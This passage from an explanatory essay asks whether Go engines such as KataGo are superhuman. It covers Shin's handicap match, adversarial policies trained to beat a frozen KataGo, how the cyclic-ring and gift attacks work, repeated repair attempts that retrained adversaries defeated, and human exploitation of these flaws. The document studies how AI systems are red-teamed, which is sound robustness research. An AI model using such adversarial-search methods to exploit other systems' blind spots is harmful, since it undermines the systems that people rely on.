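Some of Shin's gain also came from preparing for this opponent. Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026) quotes him saying he had completely given up his own style to play defensively. That preparation may not help him against another engine or against people. A judge could separate the two effects by having Shin play an equally strong engine he hasn't studied.

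For the same reasons, Shin's result doesn't transfer to Lee's match in 2016.

### Playing from behind

A handicap changes what both players are trying to do. The human can give up a few points to settle a complicated area, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes. The engine has to catch up, which takes different skills from playing well in an even position.

Suppose White is 15 points behind and can play either a quiet move or a trap. The quiet move keeps the margin at 15. The trap loses 1 point if Black finds the right answer and gains 20 if Black misses it. An engine that chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong plays the quiet move, because such an opponent would find the answer. But if a human would miss it 30% of the time, the trap gives White a 30% chance of taking the lead and improves White's average result from 15 points behind to about 10.

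KataGo's handicap mode addresses this problem. Its developer, David Wu, explained the method in *KataGo new run*, posting as lightvector. In some training games, one copy of KataGo searches more positions per move than the other but starts at a disadvantage. The network receives an extra input that identifies the stronger side. That side learns to make the game messy, and the weaker side learns to play solidly. When a user turns the mode on, the network evaluates positions as a contest between a strong player and a weaker one.

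If these features were weaker than usual in Seoul, the match understates how large a handicap KataGo can give. Shin noticed that KataGo didn't gamble when it was behind, and Morse thinks KataGo might have won game 2 with full handicap settings.

KataGo's strange second move in game 1 complicates this explanation. Morse thought the move "astoundingly unlikely" unless the handicap mode was on. If the settings changed after game 1, Shin won his two games against a different configuration of KataGo from the one that beat him. The organisers could settle this by publishing KataGo's configuration and search logs for all three games.

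Strong grandmasters used to beat standard chess engines fairly easily when the engine started without a knight. Developers have since trained versions of Leela, an open-source engine, specifically for games that it starts a piece down. Chess players report that these versions beat grandmasters even when starting without a knight. So a handicap result for a standard engine is better read as a lower limit on the head start that a similar engine could give after training for handicap games.

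Morse says the sponsors of Shin's match may keep the two stones next year but turn on KataGo's handicap mode and let it compute during Shin's turns. If KataGo then wins, it will be unclear which change made the difference. Changing one setting at a time would be more informative, although Shin's extra year of preparation could also affect the result.

A handicap match can also fail to expose a program's worst faults. Morse says that cyclic attacks played no part in Shin's wins, and he thinks it would have been "lame" for Shin to try one. The three games therefore measure KataGo's margin only in the kinds of positions that Shin chose to play.

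## Search for positions the program misplays

Even thousands of ordinary games may never reach a program's worst positions. KataGo's best-known weakness involves large ring-shaped groups of stones. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, large rings that aren't already safe probably arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, a 60-game series like AlphaGo Master's would have about a 94% chance of containing none.

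Opponents also have no reason to aim for such a position unless they know the program will misplay it, because the moves that build it lose points against correct replies.

Self-play removes the faults that a copy of the program can exploit, but it doesn't reliably remove the rest, because the copy misjudges the same positions and so neither side steers towards them. Somebody has to look for these positions on purpose. In the earlier formula $p = (1-f)\,w$, where $f$ is the share of games in which a fatal fault appears, the searcher tries to raise $f$ from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

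### Training an opponent against a frozen target

An *adversarial policy* is a program trained to beat one particular opponent by finding its faults, not to play well in general. Wang and colleagues trained theirs against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses. They had "gray-box" access, so they could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but not its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access.

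The adversary trained with a modified version of KataGo's own method. KataGo learns from both sides of its games against itself. The adversary played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also searched differently from an ordinary engine, which chooses its opponent's replies the same way it chooses its own moves. When the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it drew the reply from KataGo's network. The search could therefore favor a move that the correct reply would defeat, if KataGo usually replied incorrectly.

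The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues started it against early versions that didn't search. Whenever it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version. Once it faced the latest network, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits a move.

What a win against the program shows depends partly on how much compute it took to train the opponent. Anyone can beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer, but that would reveal no particular fault in KataGo. Wang and colleagues wanted an opponent that takes little compute to train and beats KataGo, but loses to players whom KataGo beats.

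Their first adversary took about 20 days of computing on a single V100, an Nvidia graphics card for data centres, or 0.13% of the computing they estimate was used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of their games by getting it to pass too early. The computer rules in use don't remove dead stones at the end, so a few hopeless adversary stones inside KataGo's territory stopped that territory from counting. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by 86.

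Some Go players dismissed this result because it relied on a quirk of the rules, according to the forum post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023). Their objection was reasonable, since the trick exploits how the rules count dead stones, and it stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and repeated the training, the new adversary won by capturing stones.

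### Results of the second adversary

The second adversary took about 2,223 V100-days, or 14% of the estimate for KataGo. A version from earlier in its training had used only 7.6% and already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The finished adversary, searching 600 positions a move, had these results against the unmodified KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's share of wins |
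|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, but its 95% interval is about 58% to 84%, so the adversary probably still had the better chance of winning. Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search for a billion visits in each of five positions where it had its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

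More search helps in easier cases. KataGo was tested on the last position it could have won in each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits a move. With 500,000 visits, it picked a winning move in eight of the ten positions. The adversary partly compensated during training by setting longer traps against opponents that searched more. These took about eight moves to spring, instead of about six.

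The argument that this version of KataGo was superhuman relies on the chain of rating estimates described earlier. Those estimates put it at 4,500 with 512 visits, when the top human was rated 3,845. For a related network, Wang and colleagues estimated a gain of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or about 148 per doubling. If that rate also holds here, KataGo was rated about 4,940 at 4,096 visits, and the best human would win about one game in 550. Even if this estimate were off by hundreds of points, KataGo would still be stronger than every human in ordinary play.

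The adversary itself is a poor player. As a public bot on the Go server KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Tony Wang, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The project's web page *Human games* says these games may understate the adversary's strength, because it was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. The page adds that a better model of human opponents probably would not have helped much.

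Elo arithmetic can fail badly on results like these. Winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a rating lead of about 620 points. Adding that to KataGo's rating of 4,940 would place a 17-kyu player about 1,700 points above the best professional.

### How the cyclic attack works

In the *cyclic attack*, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group, while other enemy stones surround the ring from outside. The ring doesn't have two eyes, so to survive, KataGo must capture the inner group or break through the outer stones before the ring's liberties run out. This is usually easy, because the inner group has few liberties.

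Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's win rate was above 90% before move 10. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary began a small group that any good player would consider dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edge and let KataGo take the centre.

From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones as the core of the trap. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo to form a connected ring around them and slowly surrounded that ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo didn't play them, and it lost the ring and the game.

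David Wu attributes this error to KataGo's network counting the same liberties more than once. The network's layers pass information about a group from point to point. In a ring, that information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties. It might then rate a ring with four liberties as being as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

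An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the closed ring itself causes the error, although it doesn't prove that double counting is the reason. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of a single stone, which opened the ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and left the safety of every group and the best next moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A judge could use the same comparison as a consistency check without needing a stronger engine.

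The LessWrong comment suggests why training hadn't corrected the error. Handling large rings properly probably requires a more complicated calculation, which would use some of the network's capacity. If such rings almost never decide a training game, that capacity is more useful for something else. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, appear in every game and cause no trouble.

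### A person can learn it

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero without help from a computer during play, when each program searched 100,000 positions a move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else.

In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which completing the ring was KataGo's best move. He surrounded the ring at move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

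Handicap results measure an engine's strength only against opponents who don't use the attack. Pelrine beat the KGS bot after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start of more than 100 points at 12 points per extra stone. Judged by that result alone, Pelrine, an amateur, would be at least nine stones stronger than an engine that gives professionals two or more.

Pelrine's method also worked better against other engines than the program he learned it from did. Without further training, that program, the adversary, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have since used the cyclic attack to beat both engines, as well as FineArt and Sai. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* reports that the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated it on YouTube in April 2023. The adversary's moves were partly fitted to the way KataGo responds, while people could learn the general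 idea and adapt it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began adding positions from the cyclic attack to KataGo's training. He spent hours preparing contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's games against itself then started from these positions.

Before long, the original adversary rarely won. Against a network from May 2023, it won about 6% of its games when KataGo didn't search and none of 400 when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100-days, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits. The adversary still captured a ring, but now in the middle of one side instead of the corner.

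Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They trained new adversaries against newer official KataGo networks and against each of two further defences they built.

| Defence | New adversary | KataGo-type target's visits | Adversary's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, network of December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
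| Added positions, network of December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, network of May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

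In the *gift attack*, which doesn't use a ring, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back. That recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. Because KataGo can't recapture immediately, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, but KataGo still makes the mistake. The attack becomes much weaker when KataGo searches more.

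For the defence in rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the repaired KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each defence phase, 18% of the training games were against the adversary. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the current adversary, but it could be beaten again with a small change in the ring's size, position or contents. Human players find those variants about equally easy to handle.

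The final defended version was also weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against it, a gap of about 115 Elo points. The defence did help somewhat, since the separately trained adversary in the fifth row of the table won only 4% of its games when the defended version used 4,096 visits.

The last defence tested whether the cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. It also lost to cyclic attacks. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never played against it. So convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training through self-play, though they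 don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Showing that a defence fails is easier than showing that it works. An adversary that wins after using 5% of the target's training compute shows that 5% is enough. If an attack fails, a better method might still succeed with the same compute. The compute used in successful attacks is therefore an upper limit on what is needed to beat the programs.

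### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The latest KataGo network tested in published attack experiments dates from May 2024, so the evidence about later versions is weaker. Nate Morse told Lantz in 2026 that the best-known attacks no longer work, because KataGo has trained on the positions it misplayed. He also believes KataGo has many other faults, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring.

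Morse is probably right that someone who copies Pelrine's games would now lose. But the networks of May 2023 and December 2023 had also learned to resist the old attack, and both lost to retrained adversaries. KataGo has had two more years of training since May 2024, which may have fixed the weakness or may only have made the next variant of the attack harder to find.

A new test would take relatively little compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from an earlier one, and training it took about 290 additional V100-days, or 0.7% of the compute that had gone into KataGo by then. Running the same kind of training against a 2026 network would show whether the repairs now work against rings in general. Until someone does this, the KataGo that played Shin has not been shown to resist a new attack.

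### Does "superhuman" include resistance to attack?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes the strict view that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it. Others still use the word but qualify it. Scientific American quotes Adam Gleave, who managed the original project, as saying his team now calls these programs "typically superhuman". Wu describes them as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

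Tseng and colleagues give a precise version of the strict view. A program isn't *human-robust* if an observer who knows everything about the game could choose a moment to hand control to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. KataGo fails this test even if the person is an amateur, because an amateur would capture the group inside the ring.

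This test can be too demanding when the substitute is a professional. Even Shin might fail it, since the professional could step in just before one of his rare blunders. But Shin doesn't need an amateur's help to beat a 17-kyu player, so the test with an amateur substitute identifies a fault that KataGo has and top humans don't.

A fairer objection to the strict view is that it lets humans adapt but not the program. Shin would learn from his first loss to a strange trick, while the frozen KataGo lost to the same one in 973 of 1,000 games. This is a good reason not to conclude that KataGo understands Go less well than people do. But it doesn't help someone who has to rely on a fixed version of the program, because that version will keep losing to the same trick.

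The "on average" view has to specify the opponents. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against top players who don't use the attack, and 1 in 15 against players who use it as well as Pelrine did. If a share $a$ of its opponents use the attack, its overall share of wins is

$$0.99\,(1-a) + 0.07\,a.$$

This drops below 90%, Wang and colleagues' threshold for "strongly superhuman", once about 10% of opponents use the attack. Nobody used it in 2021, so the same network could be superhuman on average then and fail the standard after a popular video taught people the attack.

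Morse thinks we learn little about Go by searching for such faults. He told Lantz that any player has faults if someone hunts for them, and that KataGo's developers can train each one away. He is right that every player has faults, but he leaves out how large they are. Professionals make mistakes that equal or stronger players can punish, while KataGo's mistake let a novice-level program win almost every game.

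Training programs to correct known faults has had mixed results. Each repair stopped the attack it targeted, but retrained cyclic adversaries still beat KataGo. At 4,096 visits, they won 47% of their games against its May 2023 network, 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network. Training on the known positions had therefore not removed the weakness by May 2024. The figures don't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat, because the adversaries were trained differently.

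Morse has a stronger case about Shin's match, because a win by cyclic attack would have shown nothing about how well Shin reads or judges ordinary positions. The attack matters when the question is whether any human can beat KataGo, but not when it is whether KataGo is a good teacher of the opening.

### How long the Kasparov Window stays open

The length of Yudkowsky's Kasparov Window depends on when people can no longer exploit the flaws of a partly superhuman program. The main matches show roughly when this happened in chess.

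| Date | Human player | Program | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½ out of 6 |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 out of 8 |
| January to February 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3 out of 6 |
| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2 out of 4 |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½ out of 6 |
| November to December 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2 out of 6 |

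In 2002 and 2003, the best humans could still exploit a program's weaknesses. Kasparov won a game against X3D Fritz by blocking the position with pawns, which left the program moving its pieces back and forth aimlessly. But in 2005 Adams, one of the world's leading players, got only one draw against Hydra, and in 2006 Kramnik didn't win a game against Deep Fritz.

If the window opened in May 1997, it closed either about eight years later, with Hydra's win, or nine and a half years later, with Kramnik's second match. The start date is debatable, because Deep Blue may have been weaker than Kasparov overall. Chess programs seem to have been near human strength for much of this period, with superhuman calculation but poor long-term planning.

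In Go, the window opened no later than March 2016. Judging by match results, it closed either in January 2017, when Master had won 60 games in a row, or in May 2017, when Master beat Ke Jie. Grace dates superhuman play to May 2017. The window therefore lasted 10 to 14 months, roughly a tenth as long as in chess.

Pelrine's wins in 2022 fit Yudkowsky's definition, because a human understood a flaw in a program far above human level and exploited it to win repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues report that human experts could also reproduce several of the newer attacks on the defended networks. If those wins count, the window in Go was still open in May 2024, more than eight years after Lee's match.

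The window may never have closed in between. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo shared the weakness, which suggests that Go engines had it for years before anyone noticed. But Pelrine needed an adversarial program to learn of the flaw, and people without one had failed to find it for at least three years. The window may therefore have closed in 2017 only for people who couldn't study a trained adversary.

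The date when chess programs overtook the best humans is also based on games against unaided players. Kramnik's defeat by Deep Fritz in 2006 shows that one of the best players couldn't find a winning method against that version of the program. A systematic search for its faults might have found one.

People are also more likely to find a fault by themselves when more of them try. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-against-five video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. The AI company OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. By OpenAI's count, the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games. It lost 42 games to 29 different teams, so some teams won more than once, and one reportedly won ten in a row.

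Luck is a very unlikely explanation for such a streak. Even a team with a 10% chance of winning each game would win a given set of ten only once in ten billion tries. The team had probably found a way of playing that the program handled badly. But those ten games lowered OpenAI Five's overall share of wins by only about 0.14 percentage points. Someone looking only at the total would miss the streak, so public test results should list wins by opponent and show whether anyone can repeat a win.
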